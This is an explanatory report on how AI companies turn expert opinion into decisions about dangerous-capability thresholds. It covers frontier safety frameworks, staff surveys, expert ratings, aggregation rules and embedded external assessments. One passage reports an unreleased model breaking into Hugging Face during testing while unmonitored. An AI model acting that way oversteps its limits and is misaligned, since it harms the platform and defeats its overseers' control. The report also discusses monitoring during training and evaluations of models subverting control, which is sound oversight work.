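# How expert judgment is combined to set dangerous capability thresholds for AI

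## What a capability threshold is and where expert judgment enters

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model needs stronger safeguards. The companies that train the most capable models describe these thresholds, and the safeguards required at each, in published policies known as frontier safety frameworks. The thresholds mostly concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

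There is little direct evidence about where these levels lie. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, mentions the lack of historical data and the possibility of unprecedented failures. So developers ask virologists, chemists, security researchers and other specialists, who disagree. Someone then has to combine their opinions to set a threshold, and later to decide whether a particular model has crossed it.

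### The if-then rule

A threshold in a framework is a developer's promise to take certain actions if a model has a certain capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. It requires OpenAI to sufficiently minimize the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

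Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained a stricter promise. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists in one column what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and in another what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide column on its own. In that column, the capability descriptions now mostly trigger a duty to make "a strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely.

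Not every framework has thresholds of this kind. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared twelve companies' policies and found capability thresholds in nine.

### Capability, risk, compute and cut score

People use the word "threshold" for several different quantities. An invented example, with invented figures, separates them.

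Suppose a government will tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses AI to cause a biological disaster with more than a thousand deaths. This limit is a risk threshold, which states the probability and severity of a harm without describing any model. The government's advisers estimate that the chance would exceed the limit once a model could coach a biology graduate through work that normally requires a specialist. That level of ability is a capability threshold. Testers cannot observe the ability directly, so they give the model 100 laboratory troubleshooting questions and treat a cut score of 70 correct answers as a sign that the model has it. Testing every model would be expensive, so they test only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, called a compute threshold.

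Every step in this chain can go wrong separately. A model might score 75 and still be of little use to a graduate who lacks manual skill. A developer with a better training method might build a dangerous model below the compute limit, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter.

Risk thresholds have the most direct link to what people care about, and other industries use them. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. The Forum judges that AI risk is currently hard to estimate. Capability thresholds have become the usual choice because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely linked to harm than computation is. But a developer still needs a reason to think that a given level of capability leads to a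 given level of harm, and that reason is usually, at least in part, an expert's opinion.

### The wording for biology and chemistry

The table gives the main phrases from three companies. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest on 2 December. OpenAI's come from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties and which exists alongside its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's come from the general definition in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025. That definition covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse along with other domains.

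| Company | Level | Key phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons (CB-1) | Can "significantly help" people "with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons |
| OpenAI | Tier 2 | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice actors", enabling them to create known threats |
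| OpenAI | Tier 3 | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the full cycle for a biological threat "without human intervention" |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level (general definition) | The "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path |

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish helping novices with known weapons from making new ones, but the details differ more than the table shows. Both describe uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a stated baseline without it. OpenAI's baseline for novices is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's footnotes define the "small number" of specialists the model would replace as something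 like hundreds, and the weapons as ones that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Google DeepMind's thresholds can also differ in type from OpenAI's. The cyber level in version 3.0 of its framework depends on whether the model gives enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's cyber levels describe what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore meet OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. They also note that Anthropic has no cyber threshold, having dropped the category in version 3.0 of its own policy.

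Companies continue to revise this wording. Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, adding a class of lower "tracked" levels in certain domains. According to the summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger a proportionate assessment before a model reaches a critical level. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would also change its Preparedness Framework.

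### Four questions for experts

Experts help set a threshold by answering four questions, and an expert on one question may know little about another.

Experts can estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A specialist might estimate how many groups would attempt an attack in a year, how many would succeed with and without the model, and how many people would die. Elicitation is the use of structured questions to obtain such estimates from experts, along with their uncertainty. (AI developers also use the word for getting a model to show its full abilities.) The estimates can be very imprecise. Anterola and colleagues tried to express the companies' thresholds as expected harm per year. For cyberattack, the best studied of the misuse risks, they use a figure of about 500 billion dollars for worldwide damage before any contribution from AI, with a 90 percent interval from 100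 billion to 1 trillion. Most of their other inputs are their own assumptions, which they would like to replace with elicited estimates and better data. For biology, they found too little evidence to support a number.

To set a threshold, Google DeepMind's analysts identify the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then ask what minimum abilities a model would need to complete one. They need to know what currently stops people from causing that harm. If the obstacle is hands-on skill, a model that only recites the literature is well short of the threshold, but if the obstacle is finding the right information, the same model may be over it.

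Part of this work is deciding what the threshold means. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met, among other ways, when AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. In July 2026 the company had to decide whether steady or slowing progress would also count if it would be far slower without AI tools, a question no experiment could have settled. Anthropic decided that it would not, since the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

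Companies differ in how they decide which test results show that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI chooses performance levels in advance that indicate a model may have reached one. It adds that on some of its tests, a low score can help show that a model is below the threshold, but a high score does not establish that it is above. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance in 2024 because, it said, such tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and its most accurate tests changed too often to fix beforehand. In its current policy, Anthropic repeats that it cannot say in much detail which evaluations will decide, which leaves more to the judgment of the people who read the results.

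Deciding whether a particular model has reached a threshold also takes judgment. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and held this "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of the case that the model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold rested on sessions in which experts and non-experts probed it. They saw it fail at strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance, so the finding depended largely on what people thought of the model's answers. Judgment plays a similar role outside biology. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its then-current threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

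Experts often cannot tell whether a model has reached a threshold, so it matters a great deal whether the trigger rule, the condition under which safeguards must start, counts doubt for or against starting them. A rule-out is a confident finding that a model is below a threshold, and under a rule-out standard safeguards must start whenever nobody can make that finding. OpenAI took this approach with Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that test results and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattack. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* recounts that Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 while unsure whether the model had met the threshold.

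These questions are easy to confuse. If a company asks a panel whether a model is dangerous, one member may say yes because she expects many attackers, another because he would set the threshold low, and a third because she trusts the test. Whether the panel agreed or split, its answer would be hard to interpret.

### How much risk is acceptable

How much risk society should accept is separate from the four questions. A virologist may know better than anyone how much easier a model makes it to build a weapon, but that knowledge gives her no special authority to decide whether the benefits of releasing the model are worth a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. The Frontier Model Forum says that setting risk thresholds involves difficult "normative tradeoffs" that many parties should work out together. Anthropic and OpenAI treat this decision as a separate step. Anthropic's periodic risk reports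 must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and OpenAI has a procedure for accepting the risk that remains after safeguards.

Value judgments are hard to separate from factual ones. Anthropic's lower threshold, for example, uses the word "significantly." Two experts could agree that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 2 percent to 4 percent and still disagree about whether this is significant help, because one thinks any doubling is intolerable and the other thinks 4 percent is small. OpenAI's "meaningful" has the same problem. Choosing a cut score also involves a value judgment, because a lower score produces more false alarms but misses fewer dangers. When a panel disagrees over a word like "significantly," more evidence about the model may not resolve the disagreement. If the panel instead estimates the uplift in numbers, and whoever is responsible for the decision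 judges whether it is significant, the estimates at least show whether the experts disagree about the size of the uplift or about how much is acceptable.

### What the commitments and laws require

Governments have built on the companies' frameworks and mostly let the companies choose the thresholds. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Although this wording refers to risk, most companies have responded by describing capabilities.

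California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds. According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks of contributing materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. This definition sets a severity but no tolerable probability, and a risk threshold needs both. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, calls for a safety and security framework with measurable risk tiers that the developer defines by what models can do.

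These provisions do not include an aggregation rule, the procedure for combining several experts' answers into one. OpenAI's governance framework, designed to meet both SB 53 and the European code, shows what a developer may do without one. OpenAI lists test results, expert consultations and expert probing of the model among its evidence. Whether a model has reached a tier then depends on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the passage contains no rule for resolving disagreement among the experts consulted.

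## How AI companies turn expert advice into a decision

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, specialists supply evidence and advice, and senior staff or internal councils decide whether a model has reached a threshold. None of the three publishes a formula for combining the specialists' views. Anthropic comes closest in its system cards, the documents that describe its tests of a model, where it has counted employees' answers to a survey question and reported the median of experts' ratings.

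### Anthropic

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic lists the sources it drew on when it chose its earlier thresholds: commissioned research reports, discussions with specialists, input from expert forecasters, published research, conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, and internal discussions. The list does not show how much weight Anthropic gave each source or what it did when a forecaster and a biologist disagreed.

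Under its current policy, Anthropic records its decisions mainly in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft and comments and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer also makes judgment calls about what the policy means.

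Once they have approved a report, they send it, with their decision and the internal feedback, to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Usually they only have to inform these bodies. But the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, which is the claim that its models add little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks.

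The directors and trustees receive the feedback, so they may learn that some staff disagreed. But the procedure doesn't require anyone to count how many experts thought a model had crossed a threshold, or to explain why the two decision-makers sided with one group over another.

Outside reviewers have a more formal way to disagree. Anthropic must commission at least one external review when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request a review in other cases and required its approval for the choice of reviewers. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewers must state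 whether they disagree with any key claim and why. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings and restricts only the publication of confidential information, so they can criticise how the company handled the review.

The weakness is that reviewers comment after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. They receive it within a week of the board and the Trust getting it, and then have 30 days to comment. A published objection can change the decision only if the company reopens it, though it can influence the next one. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust do theirs, and may later require this. It calls the arrangement an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews.

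Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the assessment of risks from misaligned models. The review may catch errors in the argument, but it can't replace an independent opinion because the assessment is about Claude.

Anthropic can act without a finding about a threshold. In version 3.1 of its policy, it clarified that it can pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

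### OpenAI

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Top management appoints the group's members, who are leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical level and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a designee can accept or reject the group's recommendation and makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

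The group can ask independent specialists to assess the evidence. A specialist in biological risk, for example, might interpret the test results without being an expert on AI. The group weighs these opinions with other information and can disagree with them. OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. The record gives the group's position, so it could look the same whether the members were unanimous or narrowly divided.

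OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm claims about critical capabilities and safeguards or provide more evidence about them, and to protect against blind spots. These aims can conflict. Checking a company's claim for problems is easier than estimating the model's ability from scratch, but an expert who starts from the claim may be more likely to end up near the company's answer.

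OpenAI has already misjudged one of its own models in an important case. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. The following month OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and, it said, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

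The most concrete change is that OpenAI now requires new monitoring during all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models at least as capable as its model Sol. The monitoring samples every token (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and adds roughly 20 percent to the computation needed. Constantin also reports that the company paused such training for about two weeks. The monitoring rule depends less on expert opinion than the framework's thresholds do. Someone still has to judge whether a new model is as capable as Sol, but the monitoring can start without agreement on how much damage the model could do.

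### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's framework describes the documents that staff must produce in more detail than the people who judge them. Under version 3.0, the company's evaluations include alert thresholds, which are meant to warn staff before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. If a model reaches that level, the company must make a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, and an "appropriate governance function" must find it adequate before the model is released widely.

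An earlier version, from February 2025, was more specific. It named Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of bodies that might approve a response plan. But the framework doesn't explain how many council members have to agree, whether any come from outside Google, or what happens to a minority opinion, so an outsider can't tell whether one worried expert could stop a release.

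### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

The clearest published example of a company turning many opinions into a finding about a threshold concerns AI research rather than biology. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic applied a rule-out standard to this threshold.

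Anthropic at first expected to rule out the threshold with an easier test of whether a model could perform a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that failed was clearly not ready to replace a researcher, but one that passed might still be well short of that, so the test stopped being useful once models began to pass it. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests in this area. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its determination rested mainly on a staff survey.

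| Model | Staff surveyed | Answers about replacing an entry-level researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | None thought that it could |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Five at first thought this was already possible or likely within three months; none did after follow-up |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | One thought that it already could; four gave it a 50 percent chance with three more months of work |

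The people surveyed about Opus 4.5 were among Anthropic's heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic concluded that the model lacked the broad, coherent problem-solving the job requires, but believed that a model with very effective supporting software might not be far from the threshold.

The wording for Opus 4.6 was more demanding. Anthropic asked whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. This is partly a forecast, so two employees could agree about what the model could do that day and still answer differently because one expected the tools to improve faster.

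Anthropic contacted all five people who had given the more worrying answers. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with those. For example, a respondent might think that the model could soon replace a researcher, but also that it probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that each person had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. In the published result, none of the 16 believed the model could meet the description.

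With Mythos Preview, Anthropic didn't discuss the question with respondents and left their answers as they were. It suspected that discussion would have lowered the numbers, as had happened with Opus 4.6.

### Objections to the surveys

The surveys were small. If the 16 people had been a random sample of staff, finding none who believed the model could replace a researcher would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with about one in six employees believing it. The more important question is whether the model really could do the job, and a bigger survey wouldn't help much to answer it. Anthropic's researchers use the same tools on similar projects and talk to each other, so if they are wrong, many of them will probably be wrong for the same reason.

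Employees also have a stake in the answer. They may own shares whose value depends on new releases, and they may not want to create extra work for their colleagues. But people who use a product all day may also be enthusiasts who overrate it, and it isn't obvious which bias is larger. Employees do know better than nearly any outsider what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does.

People can also be bad at judging how much AI helps them. In the Opus 4.6 survey, employees' estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30 percent to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. Some of this spread may reflect real differences between jobs. But in a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early that year, and afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster.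 Models have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date. But the programmers were wrong about even the direction of the effect, which is still a reason to be careful with self-reports.

The follow-up is the most serious problem. It was reasonable to check whether people had understood the question, and discussion can correct real mistakes. But if a company only checks the answers that would trigger safeguards, every correction moves the result away from triggering them. The survey team would never contact an employee who said no because she was imagining a more senior job than the threshold describes. A colleague who phones to ask why you gave an unusual answer also puts some pressure on you, even if he doesn't mean to. It would have been fairer to send the same clarification to all 16 people and let them answer again in private.

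The aggregation rule also made a difference. Anthropic's finding was a count of people who held a belief, which hides how confident they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 11 of the 16 had seen a 5 percent chance that the model met the description, and the other five had seen a 60 percent chance. The average is about 22 percent, which would be hard to call confidently ruling anything out. If the five then lowered their estimates to 40 percent after a conversation, the count of people who thought the model more likely than not met the description would be zero, but the average would still be 16 percent.

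Anthropic accepted some of this. It wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that it expected such assessments to become substantially more ambiguous. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to rely only on subjective assessments. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This was a good answer because, above the threshold, the policy mainly required a security standard that Anthropic already applied to its strongest models and a written case about the risks of misaligned goals. Since Anthropic wrote a similar document anyway, an error in the survey would matter much less.

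That reply is weaker when crossing a threshold would mean delaying a release or spending a great deal on security. Version 3 of the policy also replaced the entry-level threshold with a much higher one. A model now meets the threshold if it can substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed in the way described earlier. If progress does double in speed, Anthropic still has to judge whether it is "plausible" that automation is substantially responsible. A survey could inform that judgment, but the policy doesn't specify how many people would have to find it plausible.

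### Experts' ratings of help with biology and chemistry

For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic relies more on subject experts. Before releasing Mythos Preview, it had more than a dozen specialists probe whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. They rated how much the model helped on a scale that went up to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model multiplies an expert's efforts and saves meaningful time. Two of the biologists gave it a 3, meaning that using it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

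A panel like this has advantages over the staff survey, because the raters know what a workable plan in their field looks like and a scale preserves more information than a yes or no. But their ratings are only indirect evidence of how much the model would help novices. An expert who already knows how to do something may be unimpressed by help that a graduate student would find invaluable. An expert can also get more out of the model than a novice would, by knowing which questions to ask and spotting a good suggestion among several bad ones.

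The median is also an odd summary to use for ruling something out. If five of twelve raters gave the model the highest possible score and the other seven gave it a 2, the median would still be 2. The median usefully protects the result from one or two eccentric raters, but an unusually high rating may come from the only person who asked about the right part of the problem. Anthropic also reported the higher ratings, but it didn't publish a rule for how many ratings of 3 or 4 would have changed its conclusion.

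Someone had to weigh the specialists' impressions against test scores and trials with human participants, because Anthropic didn't calculate its decision from the specialists' ratings.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Researchers associated with the nonprofit SaferAI have compared the companies' policies with risk management in older safety-critical industries. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies against 65 criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

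Stelling and colleagues found that almost no companies stated a risk threshold in numbers. Companies also generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and did not look systematically for risks nobody had yet identified.

A company that sets no numerical limit on risk has nothing to compare its experts' estimates with. Experts might estimate that a model raises the annual chance of a catastrophe by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A company with a limit of 1 in 10,000 can see that this disagreement matters, because the limit falls inside the range. Without a limit, the company's leaders can call the risk acceptable at either end of the range, and nobody can show that they broke their own policy.

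The grades measure only what companies wrote, and a company could follow a vague policy carefully or ignore a precise one. A criterion that rewards numbers may also reward false precision, given how little data there is about biological risk. The study came out before Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and the changes at Google DeepMind and OpenAI later that year, so its scores don't describe the current policies. Anthropic has made a related criticism of its own approach, writing that asking for strong arguments instead of fixed tests "creates a challenge", since developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to determine which arguments are adequate.

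### Embedded assessments and what happens in a dispute

Third parties have begun to get more direct access to the evidence. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems, documents and staff. In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that developers start hosting these assessments immediately. It proposed that they be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way for evaluators to escalate concerns.

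On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on differing terms. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's arrangement to contract work.

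Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the most detail about disputes. Transluce staff were due to spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. If they disagree with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, they first go to their contact at the company. They can then take the matter to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or raise it with the committee directly if that isn't enough. OpenAI decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it received and how this affected its conclusions.

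Transluce has editorial control over its report and takes no payment from OpenAI. However, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The committee will receive the complete findings, so the people who oversee OpenAI's decisions should see an objection even when the public doesn't. The restriction still matters for thresholds because OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards while a model is in development, and Transluce would have to keep a disagreement about such a model private.

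Apollo Research has similar protections for a longer project. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to control them. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators can publish what an employee tells them in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, the terms Mowshowitz quotes allow Apollo to disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

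Critics think this access is too narrow to find what a company has missed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its pilot doesn't amount to that. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage an employee who disagreed with a decision from telling the evaluators. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR, *OpenAI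 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

This first phase covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of the four organisations has the task of deciding whether a model has reached OpenAI's High or Critical level in biology or cyberattack. If members of the Safety Advisory Group disagree on such a question, the new agreements give the minority no additional way to reach the board, and the outside evaluators may never learn of the disagreement.

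## Writing the questions and choosing who answers them

A company has to ask all the experts the same question before it can combine their opinions. Most published thresholds can't serve as that question because they leave out information experts would need to make an estimate.

### Why "significantly help" cannot be estimated

Until May 2026, a model reached Anthropic's upper biological threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors make and deploy weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In April, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that "many models already" gave such help if this wording was taken at face value. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that this very literal reading "does not map on to the safety risks" that its Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 was below the upper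 threshold, but wrote that it was hard to be confident either way about the lower one.

The literal reading has some basis, because a model that saves a team of professionals two weeks of reading has helped them. How much that help matters depends on how long the project takes and what else could have saved the time. Experts may also compare the model with different alternatives, such as a library or last year's model, and picture different users, such as a lone graduate or a funded laboratory. They could agree about everything the model can do and still give opposite answers.

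The system card for Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.8, sets the old wording beside the current one, under which a model has to replace scarce specialists. The current wording describes a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes, that designs and deploys a new weapon from start to finish. Together with the 2023 baseline, this is a large improvement, but the wording still gives no probability or time period. The team might succeed once in fifty attempts or once in two, and might need one year or ten. The lower threshold still depends on the phrase "significantly help".

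Anthropic called the change a clarification, and believed that the arguments in its earlier system cards would also show that its models fell short of the new wording. That follows if those arguments showed that a model gave no significant help, since such a model can't replace a specialist. But Anthropic had just accepted that many models did give significant help in the literal sense. Its earlier conclusions depended on what it had meant by the phrase, which an outside expert with only the published text could not have known.

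Vague time periods cause trouble too. OpenAI's Critical level for AI research requires a model to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that this took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Anthropic's threshold requires AI progress at double the baseline rate, which amounts to one extra year of progress per year. Anterola and colleagues calculate that five times the baseline rate gives the same extra progress after three months, because 4 × 3 = 12. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold demands 24 extra months of progress, twice as much as Anthropic's. (This assumes that both companies start from the same baseline rate.)

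### A question that an expert can answer

Here is one way to rewrite the lower biological threshold, with invented details:

> Imagine 1,000 teams, each determined to make and use a known biological weapon. Each team has 100,000 dollars and three people with undergraduate science degrees but no specialist laboratory training. They can use the internet and the best AI models of 2023. How many of the teams would cause more than 1,000 deaths within two years of starting? How many would do so if they could also use the new model, with its public safeguards switched on?

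An expert can now give two numbers, with a range around each. Suppose she answers that 2 in 1,000 teams would succeed without the model and 6 would succeed with it. The model has tripled the chance of success but added only 4 successes per 1,000 attempts. A different model that helped better-equipped teams might raise the number from 200 to 300, which is only 1.5 times as many but adds 100 successes. Someone could call either increase significant, but readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference from the two numbers.

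How a question describes the safeguards matters as much as how it describes the team. Anterola and colleagues treat the conditions of release as part of the estimate, since the same model might be unacceptable if anyone can download it and acceptable if only vetted customers can use it. Experts who make different assumptions about whether attackers will get round the safeguards are answering different questions.

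Precise questions have drawbacks. Real attackers won't all be three graduates with 100,000 dollars, so the organisers need several versions of the question, and specialists have limited time to answer them. Nobody will run the experiment, so nobody can check the answer. A virologist who has no idea how many teams would succeed can still write down a number. This is a reason to insist on ranges, since a wide range at least shows the uncertainty.

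### Breaking the estimate into parts

Few people know enough to answer the whole question. Organisers can break it into parts and ask about each one separately. The usual starting point is:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The organisers do this calculation for each type of attack, once with the model and once without, and add up the differences. A model can change any of the three terms. It might lead more people to try, make their attempts more likely to succeed, or make a successful attack more harmful.

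They can then break the chance of success into steps. If an attack needs four steps, its chance of success is the chance of completing the first, times the chance of completing the second given that the team has completed the first, and so on.

Suppose that 5 teams a year attempt some attack, that a successful attack kills 2,000 people, and that the four steps have chances of 80, 20, 25 and 50 percent. Multiplying the four chances gives each attempt a 2 percent chance of success, so the expected toll is 200 deaths a year. The table shows what happens when one or more of the numbers change. All the numbers are invented.

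| Case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 80% | 20% | 25% | 50% | 2% | 200 |
| Model makes step 1 certain | 100% | 20% | 25% | 50% | 2.5% | 250 |
| Model doubles the chance at step 3 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 4% | 400 |
| No model, three routes through step 2 | 80% | 48.8% | 25% | 50% | 4.9% | 488 |
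| Three routes, and model doubles the chance at step 3 | 80% | 48.8% | 50% | 50% | 9.8% | 976 |

Perfect help with the first step raises expected deaths by only a quarter, because most teams could already complete that step. A model can therefore do extremely well on a test of knowledge and add little to the danger.

The fourth and fifth rows concern alternative routes. If a team can complete step 2 in any of three ways, each with a 20 percent chance, it fails only if all three fail. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent, so the team completes the step 48.8 percent of the time. An analyst who had thought of only one route would underestimate expected deaths by more than half. The calculation assumes that the team can try all three routes and that their outcomes are independent. If the same lack of skill would defeat the team every time, its chance of completing the step is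 closer to 20 percent.

Differences in skill between teams cause a similar problem when an attack has several steps. Suppose that half of all teams are skilled and complete each of two steps 90 percent of the time, while the rest complete each step 10 percent of the time. The average chance of completing each step is 50 percent, and multiplying the two gives a 25 percent chance of completing both, but 41 percent of teams actually do. The teams that complete the first step are mostly skilled, so 82 percent of them also complete the second. For each later step, the organisers therefore have to ask about teams that have already completed the earlier ones. An expert who answers for the average team will underestimate the attack's chance of success.

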